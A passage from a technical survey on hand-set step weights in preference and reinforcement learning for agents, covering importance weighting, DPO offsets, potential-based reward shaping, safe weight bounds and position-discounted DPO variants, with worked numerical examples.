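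Unanimous labels are common in practice. In TIPO, clipping leaves each weighted step with labels in one direction only. Outside TIPO, preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues note, so those prompts have no conflicting labels. A large model may be able to fit each label separately.

### Weights in large neural networks

In research on image and text classifiers, putting a weight outside the loss is called importance weighting. The method is old and works well for small models that must make some mistakes, because the weights determine which mistakes they make. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, studied its effect in networks large enough to make no mistakes on their training data.

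Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Flipping 5 percent of the labels made little difference, since the network could still fit them all. The language model BERT behaved similarly on a task of recognising paraphrases, but with the more extreme weights it needed over 100 passes to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune it for three or four. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) used the same design and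 reached the same conclusion.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, weights change how fast it approaches its final boundary but not the boundary itself. On the part of the data that the model can't separate, the weights do determine the solution. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explained why the weights' effect fades by pointing to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They replaced it with a tail that falls as a power of the margin. With this tail, multiplying by a weight stretches the margin instead of shifting it, so the weights kept their effect. Test accuracy was up to 9 percent higher than with the weighted logistic loss.

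Inside weights also keep their effect through long training, but in the direction the fixed-point calculation predicts. Kini and colleagues studied a loss with an outside weight, an inside multiplier and an additive offset. They proved that, for linear models on separable data, long training removes the effect of the outside weight and the offset, while the class with the smaller inside multiplier gets the larger margin. They therefore protect a rare class by giving it the smaller multiplier, whereas Lin and colleagues do the opposite with their important steps. On bird photographs in which some combinations of bird and background were rare, Kini and colleagues' approach raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1 to 75.4 percent.

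Kini and colleagues show that a small multiplier slows learning on the rare class at first, and they add offsets to compensate. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that a loss with these multipliers sometimes fails to fit the training data even when a linear model could separate it perfectly.

Between the extremes of unlimited data and a perfect fit, outside weights still work but need to be larger. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, retrained only the last layer of a network, where the number of parameters is often comparable to the number of examples. For a simplified model with squared loss, they derive the weight on a rare class that equalises the two error rates:

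ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ)

Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4. With one parameter for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the right weight is 7. If δ reaches 0.4, no weight is large enough. A designer who copies a weight from a project with more data could easily set it too low.

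None of these experiments trained agents on preferences. Still, developers typically fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights matter at that stage. The choice of weights also affects ordinary fine-tuning. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared weighting whole examples with weighting individual tokens in a 2-billion-parameter model, and with token weights the model struggled to learn the mathematics it was training on. Hand-set step weights therefore probably do affect agents, but their effect depends on the length of training, so doubling the number of passes changes it even if the weights stay the same.

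Showing an example three times is the same as giving it an outside weight of 3, so the effect of showing rare actions more often should also fade with long training. Removing common examples, however, can have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton dropped images from one class, the change in the network's predictions persisted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it.

### Setting a required margin instead

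A designer can also leave the weight at 1 and require a larger margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, do this for pairs of answers. Their motivating case is a toxic answer, which people reject much more strongly than a slightly clumsy one. The loss, known as ODPO, is

L = log(1 + e^(−(z − d)))

where the offset d grows with the difference between the two answers' scores. For a single step, d could grow with the step's importance. The gradient is −σ(d − z), so with d = 2 its size is 0.881 at z = 0 and 0.119 at z = 4, compared with 0.5 and 0.018 without the offset. If d changes sign when the label does, as a score difference would, the best margin is logit(p) + d, or 3.39 in the 80 percent case. An important step is then learned first and also ends with the larger margin.

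Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared models by how positive the reviews were and how far the model had moved from its starting point. ODPO produced between 66 and 100 percent of the models that no other model beat on both measures, depending on the amount of data. When they trained for less toxic text, ODPO produced all of the unbeaten models with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, but only 57 percent with 10,000.

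Gains were smaller in later comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Khorasani and colleagues' version of ODPO beat ordinary DPO on 52.8 percent of 800 prompts, with a 95 percent interval of 49.4 to 56.2. A simpler version, with an offset proportional to how strongly people said they preferred an answer, won on 54.8 percent. Khorasani and colleagues used one random seed and did not retune every method exhaustively.

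Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared an offset directly with an outside weight in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They trained reward models, which score answers, on 6,766 pairs that people had labelled as slightly better, better or much better (1, 2 or 3). On the RewardBench benchmark, the models trained with the plain loss and with the strength as an offset both scored 91.5, while the model trained with the strength as an outside weight scored 92.7. When they started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 for the plain loss, 93.0 for the offset and 93.7 for the outside weight. The outside weight scored highest both times, which is consistent with weights mattering when data are limited and training is short.

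When an offset is combined with an inside weight, the required margin depends on whether the weight also multiplies the offset. With an offset of 2 and a weight of 0.25, the required margin rises to 8 if the weight multiplies only the margin, as in αz − d, but stays at 2 if it multiplies the whole expression, as in α(z − d). Khorasani and colleagues tried both arrangements with a learned scale instead of a hand-set weight, and neither was consistently better.

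An offset can also override the labels. If only 20 percent of people favour an action but the designer's scores give it an offset of 2, the best margin is −1.39 + 2 = 0.61, and training pushes the agent towards the action most people reject. A positive weight can't reverse the preference at a step with its own margin, as long as labels in both directions get the same weight, because logit(p) and logit(p)/α have the same sign.

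The better choice depends on what "this step matters more" means. If it means that the agent should favour the right action more firmly, an offset is the better fit, provided the designer trusts the scores more than the labels. If it means that mistakes at this step do more harm, so the step should take priority when the model has to compromise between steps, an outside weight is the better fit, and the labels still determine the target margin. An inside weight gives the important step priority early in training but a smaller margin at the fixed point, which fits neither meaning well.

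## When rescaled step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its steps rather than from preferred and rejected pairs. It attempts a task, collects rewards and changes its policy to collect more. A designer who thinks some steps matter more can multiply the rewards for those steps by a weight. This can change which policy is best, meaning which has the highest expected total reward. Whether it does can mostly be worked out from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster.

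### The shaping theorem

Suppose a designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds the following to the reward of each step:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the longer the agent waits for it. With γ = 1, the addition is the change in score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the scores are.

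The proof adds up the extra rewards over a trajectory from s_0 to s_T:

Σ_t γ^t · [γ · Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every score in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the final situation has a score of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent has no influence over that number because it depends only on where the task starts. Shaping therefore shifts the total of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount. It shifts every policy's expected total by that amount too, so the whole order of policies survives. (In a task that never ends, the term γ^T · Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. In DPO, the constant drops out when the loss subtracts one trajectory's reward from the other's.)

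Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a row of four situations with a goal at the end. Each step along the row has a reward of −1, except the last step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed things up, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now total 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal. A simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles had a similar reward. If the designer instead scores the situations 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and adds the change in score at each step, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before shaping.

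### What the theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by the same positive number, makes the wrong policy best in at least one environment.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the additions are not changes in a score assigned to each situation, then some two paths between the same two situations collect different total additions, say 1 and 0. If the agent's only choice is between these paths, and the original reward favours the path with total 0 by 0.5, the additions make the other path better by 0.5.

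As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this result shows only that no form of shaping other than potential-based shaping is safe in every environment. People sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping has to be potential-based, but many other additions may do no harm in a particular environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such additions exist in every nontrivial environment.

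For hand-set weights, the converse matters most when a designer applies one rule everywhere. If the rule isn't potential-based, tests on ten apps are weak evidence that it will preserve the best policy on an eleventh, where the original rewards may be closer together.

### A weight is an added reward

Multiplying a reward r by a weight w is the same as adding (w − 1) · r:

w · r = r + (w − 1) · r

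Doubling a reward of 3 adds 3, and halving it subtracts 1.5. Such rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged if every step has the same positive weight, because all totals then grow or shrink in proportion. It also leaves the best policy unchanged if the additions are potential-based. Suppose every route through a task includes exactly one log-in step, which earns 1. Doubling that reward adds 1 to every route. This addition is potential-based because it equals the change in a score that is −1 before the log-in and 0 afterwards.

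Adding the same number to every step's reward can change the best policy, unlike multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can happen in tasks that end, because longer trajectories collect the added number more often. If a five-step trajectory earns 3 and a seven-step one earns 2, adding 1 to each step changes their totals to 8 and 9, so the longer one now earns more.

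Weights on a category of action usually meet neither condition. Suppose an agent can order a meal in two ways. On a delivery website, it earns 3 for refusing tracking and nothing for its other steps. In the restaurant's own app, there is no tracking to refuse, but the agent earns 2 for finding a discount and 2 for finding a suitable delivery time. The app has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the designer doubles the reward for privacy steps, the website's total rises to 6, and the agent prefers the website, where there is tracking to refuse. Any weight above 4/3 on privacy steps reverses the preference in this way.

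The doubled reward is almost a potential-based addition. If every situation after the refusal has a score of 3 and every other situation has a score of 0, then with γ = 1, refusing adds 3, just as doubling does. But the end of the task has a score of 0, so the last step of the order subtracts 3, and the website's total is 3 again. Potential-based shaping can make a reward arrive earlier, but it can't make a step worth more overall.

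Leaving the best policy unchanged is useful if the original reward already matches the intended preference, because the agent may learn faster and still end up with the same policy. If the original reward undervalues privacy, the best policy needs to change, and a guarantee that it won't is no help. The designer then has to work out how much more privacy should count, and knowing only that some steps matter more is not enough. In the meal example, the agent stays in the app at a weight of 1.3 but goes to the website at 1.4.

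Position weights can also change the best policy. If the first three steps have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, a reward of 6 at the third step counts as 4.86, which is less than a reward of 5 at the first. The weights act as a discount factor, so they favor early rewards over later ones more than the original reward does.

### How large a weight is safe

When weighting is not potential-based, the best trajectory can still survive if it leads by enough. Let R(τ) be the original total reward of a trajectory τ, and R′(τ) its total after weighting. Suppose that weighting changes no trajectory's total by more than ε and that the best trajectory, τ*, leads every other by more than 2ε. Then for any other trajectory τ,

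R′(τ*) ≥ R(τ*) − ε > R(τ) + ε ≥ R′(τ)

At worst, weighting lowers the winner's total by ε and raises the runner-up's by ε. The gap between them was larger than 2ε, so the winner stays ahead. The argument also works when outcomes are random, with R as a policy's expected total, and we compare policies that always take the same action in the same situation.

In the meal example, a weight w changes the website's total by 3(w − 1) and leaves the app's total alone. The app leads by 1, so the condition guarantees the original choice for weights between 1 and 7/6, but the choice changes only at 4/3. The condition is too strict here because it accounts for the winner's total falling by ε, and the app's total doesn't fall.

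Adding the same constant to every total does not change the winner. This gives a sharper version, in which the winner stays the same if its lead is greater than the difference between the largest and smallest changes to the totals. For the meal, this difference is 3(w − 1), which is less than 1 when w is less than 4/3.

If the lead is too small, the agent may choose a different trajectory, τ′, but the loss is at most 2ε. Since R′(τ′) is at least R′(τ*), and each total has moved by at most ε, R(τ′) is at least R(τ*) − 2ε. A designer who can't find out the lead can still use this bound to limit the possible loss.

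If a trajectory contains at most k favoured steps, each with a reward no larger than r in size, then ε is at most k · |w − 1| · r. With ten favoured steps worth up to 0.5 each, a weight of 1.1 gives an ε of at most 0.5, so a lead of more than 1 is safe. A weight of 2 raises that bound to 5. A large ε usually comes from a large k. For example, if the agent can reopen a permission screen and refuse again, only the maximum length of an attempt limits k, so even a modest weight can produce a large ε.

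The condition protects only the winner and not the ranking below it, which matters if the agent later loses access to the best trajectory.

### Rewarding an agent for checking its work

Checking is an obvious action to favour, since people generally want an agent to review its work before submitting it. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, studied a controller that decides whether a language-model agent should next observe, retrieve information, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model carries out each operation, and training changes only the controller.

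Yi and Song prove that a bonus for checking can change the best policy. In their example, the controller chooses once between submitting, which leads to a result worth 1, and checking, which leads to a result worth 0. With a bonus of λ for checking, the totals are 1 and λ, so checking becomes the better choice when λ exceeds 1. In terms of the sharper condition, submitting leads by 1 and the changes differ by λ, so a bonus below 1 leaves the best policy unchanged. The example is artificial, because checking rarely ruins good work. But checking can use up time or money that the agent needs for something else, and then the same arithmetic applies with smaller numbers.

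The controller therefore gets no bonus for any operation. It learns from recorded attempts, each weighted by exp(A/β), where A is how far the attempt's final score exceeded the average for the same task and β sets how strongly such differences count. Every step in an attempt has the same weight, so the designer does not have to specify which operations matter. Checking still became more common because it appeared more often in the better attempts. Across six types of task, the number of attempts with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080.

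Yi and Song also tested a controller that must check before every submission. The table shows changes in score from the original controller, in percentage points.

| Setting | Learned controller | Mandatory checking |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | +18.2 | +0.1 |
| Database questions | +13.2 | −0.5 |
| Coding | +10.0 | 0.0 |
| Planning | +2.6 | −2.3 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Research questions | −0.3 | −0.2 |
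| Long memory | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Multiple tools | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Mandatory checking made hardly any difference, except in planning, where it did some harm. No one trained a controller on a bonus here, but a bonus large enough to make checking always worthwhile would produce much the same behaviour as the mandatory rule. These results therefore suggest that a bonus that large would bring little benefit, but they are not evidence about the effect of a small one.

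They also don't show that checking at the right moments explains the learned controller's gains. In retail customer service, the controller checked in 17.2 percent of attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1, so turning every one of those attempts from complete failure to complete success would have raised the average by only 17.2 points. The average rose by 18.2, so something else must have improved as well. The coding gain is also hard to interpret, because the scoring method for coding gives credit for testing and checking and so already contains something like a bonus.

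### Additions that fail to cancel

The proof requires the score to be zero at the end of the task. Müller and Kudenko stress that it must also be zero when training cuts an attempt short after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent keeps the final score as a bonus. Designers can easily make this mistake if they think of the score as progress, because they will naturally give the finished task the highest score.

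In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to supply the scores. The model splits a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that errors in the ratings, however large, then cannot change the best policy. That would be a considerable advantage over having a language model write the reward directly, since mistakes in the reward can change what the agent learns to do.

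They test the claim on a task with three situations. Moving forward twice reaches the end and gives a reward of 1. Staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move forward both times, which has a value of 0.9. This policy remains the best under four sets of scores, including one with scores 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

But the test did not set the final score to zero. When every situation has a score of 1, the theorem's constant shift should lower the value from 0.9 to −0.1. Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71, and the difference of 0.81 is the final score of 1, discounted over two steps. The nonzero final score happened not to change the best policy in this test, but it could in others. If the final situation had a score of −2 and the others 0, reaching it would be worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, and the agent would do better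 to go back and forth between the first two situations forever, for a value of about −0.47.

A similar gap appears wherever the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key. The formula scores its arrival against "pick up the key", where the rating is 1, but scores its departure against "open the door", where the rating might be 0. The formula never subtracts that 1, so the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal, and the guarantee no longer holds. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal as well would restore the cancellation.

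This could matter in practice because the planner produced many unnecessary subgoals. On 20 small puzzle tasks, its plans averaged 8 subgoals, 5.3 of which matched nothing in plans written by people. Under the current formula, an agent could earn a bonus for each of these. Hounwanou and colleagues did not observe this, since they switched the shaping off in their training run. Rating each step would have taken about two language model calls, too many for their computer to handle in a reasonable time. How much such ratings speed up learning is therefore still unknown.

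### The best policy and the speed of learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent may need a long time to find it. Many simple agents estimate how much total reward each action will lead to and update these estimates as they learn. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these agents, potential-based shaping has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and adding each situation's score to the initial estimates. Good scores therefore give the agent a head start, while bad ones give it wrong estimates that it has to correct through experience.

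The ideal score for a situation is its value V under the best policy. With these scores, every best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead to choose a best action.

Even then, an agent can fail to learn a good policy in a realistic amount of time. Müller and Kudenko gave these ideal scores to an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 1, the agent overestimates every action it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. With estimates of −1, the first poor action it tries looks better than the rest, so it repeats that one. Initial estimates of 0 worked much better, and 0.01 worked best.

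Wiewiora's result does not carry over exactly to most agents built on language models, because they don't keep a table of estimates. They also train for a limited time, and the guarantee is about where training would eventually lead, so an agent that stops training early can still have habits that come from a bad score.

### Advice about actions

A potential scores situations, but much practical advice is about actions, such as "refuse tracking". In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to turn such advice into a potential. As the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential for each combination of situation and action, chosen so that the changes in potential reproduce the advice. They claimed that any advice would then leave the best policy unchanged.

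Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the claim was wrong. The sum still cancels down to −Φ(s, a), but this term depends on the action the agent is about to choose, so an action with a high potential looks worse than it is. The agent has to add back the current potential before it can compare actions fairly. The original method added back the initial potential, which was zero, even though the potential had changed since.

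Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent using the original method never learned the best route, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed that, but when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential it added back was more negative than the one that had shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction discouraged the moves that the advice recommended.

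Their remedy is to leave the rewards unchanged and phase out the advice. The agent learns the value of its actions for the task and, separately, their value according to the advice. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, with the advice value multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, the agent uses only the task values, so bad advice can't change its final policy, provided it has enough time left to recover. On a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, good advice sped up learning.

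The designer also has to choose how quickly to fade out the advice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded out bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50 because they found these settings worked best. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way.

Fading also fails when the agent still needs the extra reward. Forbes and colleagues tried it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually get a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The researchers faded this bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. It ended up behind an agent that kept the full bonus, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

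Forbes and colleagues' alternative keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would change how actions rank. The agent separately estimates each action's value for the game and for the bonus. If an action is worse for the game than the agent's usual play but the bonus would make it look better, the method lowers the bonus until the action ranks below usual play again. If an action is good for the game but the bonus would hide this, the method raises the bonus. These corrections can depend on the action, which is impossible with a potential that depends only on the situation. Every version they tested beat fading, and a version that phased in the corrections also beat the full bonus.

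Either approach could be adapted to step weights. The simplest way would be to return all the weights to 1 before training ends, but an agent with few examples of a rare step might then lose what it had learned, as the game-playing agent did. Correcting the weights step by step avoids this but requires a reliable estimate of how much each action contributes to the result, which is hard to get in long agent tasks.

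## Uneven weights when whole trajectories are compared

When a preference label compares two whole trajectories, a step weight multiplies one log ratio in a trajectory's sum, since there are no step rewards to rescale. The weight's effect depends on what that log ratio measures, which is not just the step's reward.

### What a log ratio measures

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked this out for language models, with each token as a step. Let V(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from situation s onward, after subtracting the penalty for straying from the reference policy, with V = 0 once the task is over. An action that earns r and leads to s′ is then worth r + V(s′), and the best policy adjusts the reference probabilities to match:

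π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( [r + V(s′) − V(s)] / β )

Taking logarithms gives

β · log[ π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ] = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

At the optimum, β times the log ratio is therefore the step's reward plus the change in the agent's prospects. This is the action's advantage. Over a whole trajectory the values in between cancel, as they do in the shaping theorem, and the sum is

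total reward − V(s_0)

Both trajectories start from the same task, so V(s_0) cancels in the margin, leaving the difference in total reward. The cancellation is incomplete if training cuts an attempt short, just as it can be with reward shaping.

The result is relevant to the second premise for hand-set weights, that equal weighting obscures the steps that matter. Steps with equal weights can still receive different amounts of credit. At the optimum, a routine tap that earns no reward and leaves the agent's prospects unchanged has a log ratio of zero.

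Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log ratios changed at the erroneous tokens and stayed about the same elsewhere. This example was hand-picked, and a similar inspection in *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO identified some of the good tokens, missed others, and gave high scores to some bad ones. Labels on whole answers can evidently teach a model which tokens matter, but not reliably.

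### What unequal weights leave behind

With a weight w_t on each step, the sum for the best policy becomes

Σ_t w_t · r_t − w_0 · V(s_0) + Σ_{t≥1} (w_{t−1} − w_t) · V(s_t)

The last part, which is new, adds the value of every situation the agent passes through, multiplied by the drop in weight at that point. Two trajectories usually pass through different situations, so these terms don't cancel between them. If weights fall over time, the agent gets credit for reaching a promising situation even if it then wastes the opportunity.

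Suppose an agent has to book a train. In trajectory A it finds the direct trains, a situation worth 1, but books the wrong day and earns 0. In trajectory B it finds only trains with a change, a situation worth 0.6, and books the right day for a reward of 0.6. The first step has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.25. (The values ignore the penalty for straying from the reference, and V₀ is the value at the start.)

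| | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage, step 2 | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 1 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct train, wrong day | 1 − V₀ | −1 | −V₀ | 0.75 − V₀ |
| B: train with a change, right day | 0.6 − V₀ | 0 | 0.6 − V₀ | 0.6 − V₀ |

Equal weights favour B by 0.6, which is the true difference in reward. The uneven weights favour A by 0.15.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.6 means that 65 percent of people prefer B. The best policy predicts this share exactly with equal weights but predicts 46 percent with the uneven weights, so training pushes the agent away from the best policy to fit the labels.

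Most of that push goes to the wrong step. If the agent starts from the reference policy and each log ratio moves in proportion to its gradient, the first steps supply 94 percent of the change in the margin, compared with half under equal weights. Training the agent to disfavor A therefore mostly teaches it not to search for direct trains, even though that search was the only correct part of A.

The ranking stays correct if every step after the first has an advantage of zero. The weighted sum is then w_0 times (total reward − V₀), which puts trajectories in the correct order for any positive w_0. For example, trajectory C, in which the agent finds the direct trains and books the right day for a reward of 1, beats B by 0.4 under both sets of weights. Weighting early steps more heavily is therefore fairly safe when two trajectories differ in one early decision and the agent finishes both competently.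 It is riskier when the agent still makes mistakes later, which is when it most needs the training.

Giving the late step more weight only changes which pairs are misranked. With weights of 0.25 and 1, B beats A by 0.9. But an agent that reaches a situation worth 0.3 and earns 0.3 beats one that reaches a situation worth 1 and earns 0.6, even though it earns less.

Steps can get unequal credit without these problems. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model to score an answer after every token and credits each token with the change in score. In its example, an answer to whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse scores 0.8 overall, and the opening "Yes" gets the largest credit. When the credits are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, which the model being trained can't influence. Multiplying these credits by uneven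 weights would bring back a leftover of the same form, with the reward model's scores in place of V.

### Another policy that fits the labels

The train example applies the weighted loss to the policy that is best when the penalty for straying from the reference is equally strong at every step. Li, He and colleagues let β, the strength of that penalty, vary from step to step and repeat the derivation. The values cancel again, and the weighted sum equals total reward minus a constant, so the ranking is correct. The weights then change how strong the penalty is at each step.

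In the train example, this cuts the penalty at the second step to a quarter. Suppose the data also include comparisons with C, the trajectory with the direct train on the right day. All the labels fit if β times the log ratio for booking the wrong day is −4 instead of −1, because 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Finding the direct trains keeps its proper credit, and the agent avoids the wrong day more strongly than it would under equal weights.

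How much harm the weights do therefore depends on the data. If the data contain only A and B, the agent can fit the labels equally well by blaming the search or the booking, and the gradients push it towards blaming the search. Comparisons with C rule that out, though the agent may need long training to reach −4 at a step with a small weight.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, also interpret weights as an uneven penalty that keeps the model closest to the reference at the tokens with the most weight. They concede that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that important tokens dominate the learned reward, so the model has the most to gain from exploiting the reward's errors there. That may be a good reason for caution, but a designer who gives "refuse tracking" a high weight rarely intends to keep the model close to the reference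 on that step. Inside weights on single steps also have this side effect.

The uneven-penalty reading also requires every action available in a situation to have the same weight, because V(s) sums over all of them with a single β. Many hand-set weights fail this condition. Weights based on position meet it if the agent's situation includes its full history, but weights based on the category of action don't, since "refuse tracking" and "accept tracking" appear on the same screen and may have different weights. Each step then adds an error equal to the policy's average β in that situation minus the β of the action it took. With β = 0.1 and weights of 1 and 0.25, this error is at most 0.075 per step, which is small but can add up over dozens of steps.

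Li, He and colleagues allow β to depend on the action as well, so their proof doesn't cover all the weights they use. Dutulescu and colleagues, who weight only the tokens of rejected answers, treat their weighted loss as a surrogate for the original objective, not an exact equivalent. If both answers open with the same tokens, those tokens no longer cancel in their method, because they have a weight of 1 in the preferred answer and less than 1 in the rejected one.

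A related problem arises when a loss compares two trajectories position by position after they have diverged. In the YouTube example, one agent reaches the tracking screen in a private window and the other in a normal one. These situations have different values, and that difference remains in the comparison. *TokenRatio* (2026) corrects for this with a factor that depends on the two situations but not on the actions. If the preferred answer was already ahead before the current token, the factor is below 1, which reduces the token's credit for that earlier lead.

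### Judging decisions by their prospects

In text generation, the next state is always the old text plus the new token. An agent's environment is less predictable, so β times the log ratio contains the expected value of the next state rather than the value of the state the agent reached. Its sum over a trajectory therefore measures how good the agent's decisions were, excluding the effect of luck.

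Suppose a shop has the right item in stock half the time, so ordering from it is worth 0.5 on average, while a substitute is worth 0.4 for certain. The agent orders, and the item turns out to be unavailable. The trajectory with the substitute is better by total reward, 0.4 to 0, but the order is better by 0.1 when advantages are compared, because it was the right decision given what the agent could know.

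Regret-based preference models assume that people judge trajectories in this second way, by how much each decision gave up compared with the best one available. Rafailov and colleagues point to Contrastive Preference Learning, which uses such a model to train policies directly in settings beyond text. Shi and colleagues note that the method's loss handles only pairs of equal length, which excludes most comparisons between agents. If outcomes are certain and both trajectories run from the same start to the end of the task, regret and total reward rank them the same way.

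A regret model also gives a way to test uneven weights. They are right if people mind some mistakes more than the lost reward would suggest. In the train example, the weights match a person's judgments only if that person considers booking the wrong day a quarter as serious as the lost reward would suggest.

The same test applies to weights set by category. Suppose privacy steps have a weight of 1 and all other steps have a weight of 0.25. One agent refuses tracking but fails the task, a mistake with a regret of 1. Another completes the task but accepts a tracker, a mistake with a regret of 0.3. The weighted regrets are 0.25 and 0.3, so the agent that failed ranks higher. Someone who values privacy highly might still prefer the finished task, and if the regret of 0.3 already reflects how much they mind the tracker, the higher weight on privacy counts their concern twice.

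### Weights that shrink with position

The most thoroughly tested position weights come from *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*. Its method, D²PO, multiplies the log ratio of token t by γ^t. The paper's reasons are that DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of an answer, and that models are already confident about later tokens. Both reasons concern where in the answer training has its effect, but people's preferences may depend on other parts.

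If V is discounted too, a step's log ratio times β is r + γ · V(next) − V(current). Multiplying each step by γ^t makes the values cancel in the sum and leaves the discounted total, so position weights act as a discount factor here too. Suppose the seven-step trajectory in the YouTube example earns 1 at its last step and the five-step one earns 0.9. With γ = 0.9, these count as 0.53 and 0.59, so the shorter trajectory scores higher. With γ = 0.98, they count as 0.89 and 0.83, so the longer one scores higher.

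The paper also offers a theoretical reason to choose a γ below 1. If H is the number of tokens, R the largest possible reward per token, and δ a measure between 0 and 1 of how differently the trained policy and the best policy choose, then the reward lost by the trained policy is at most

2R · (H − h + h² · δ), where h = (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

Roughly, h is the number of tokens that still count. A smaller γ leaves out more of the reward, which raises H − h, but it reduces the term that multiplies the policy's errors. The paper concludes that the best γ is between 0 and 1.

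That conclusion holds only if δ is between 1/(2H) and 1/2. Below this range, the bound is lowest at γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO. Even within the range, the bound is weak. With 500 tokens and δ = 0.01, its lowest value is 950R, at γ = 0.98, and no policy could lose more than 1,000R. The calculation also keeps δ fixed, although changing γ changes the policy that training produces.

The experiments tested γ from 0.95 to 1.02 on three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the models trained on their own answers, 0.98 gave the best results for all three on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In both benchmarks, a language model judges answers against those of another model, and length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Without length control, 0.95 scored best on AlpacaEval 2, but it also produced longer answers than 0.98.

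With γ = 1.01, all three models did worse than with DPO, and at 1.02 two of them collapsed during training. The paper treats this as evidence that emphasising later tokens is harmful. But 1.02^500 is about 20,000, so the weights also became enormous, and their size alone might explain the collapse.

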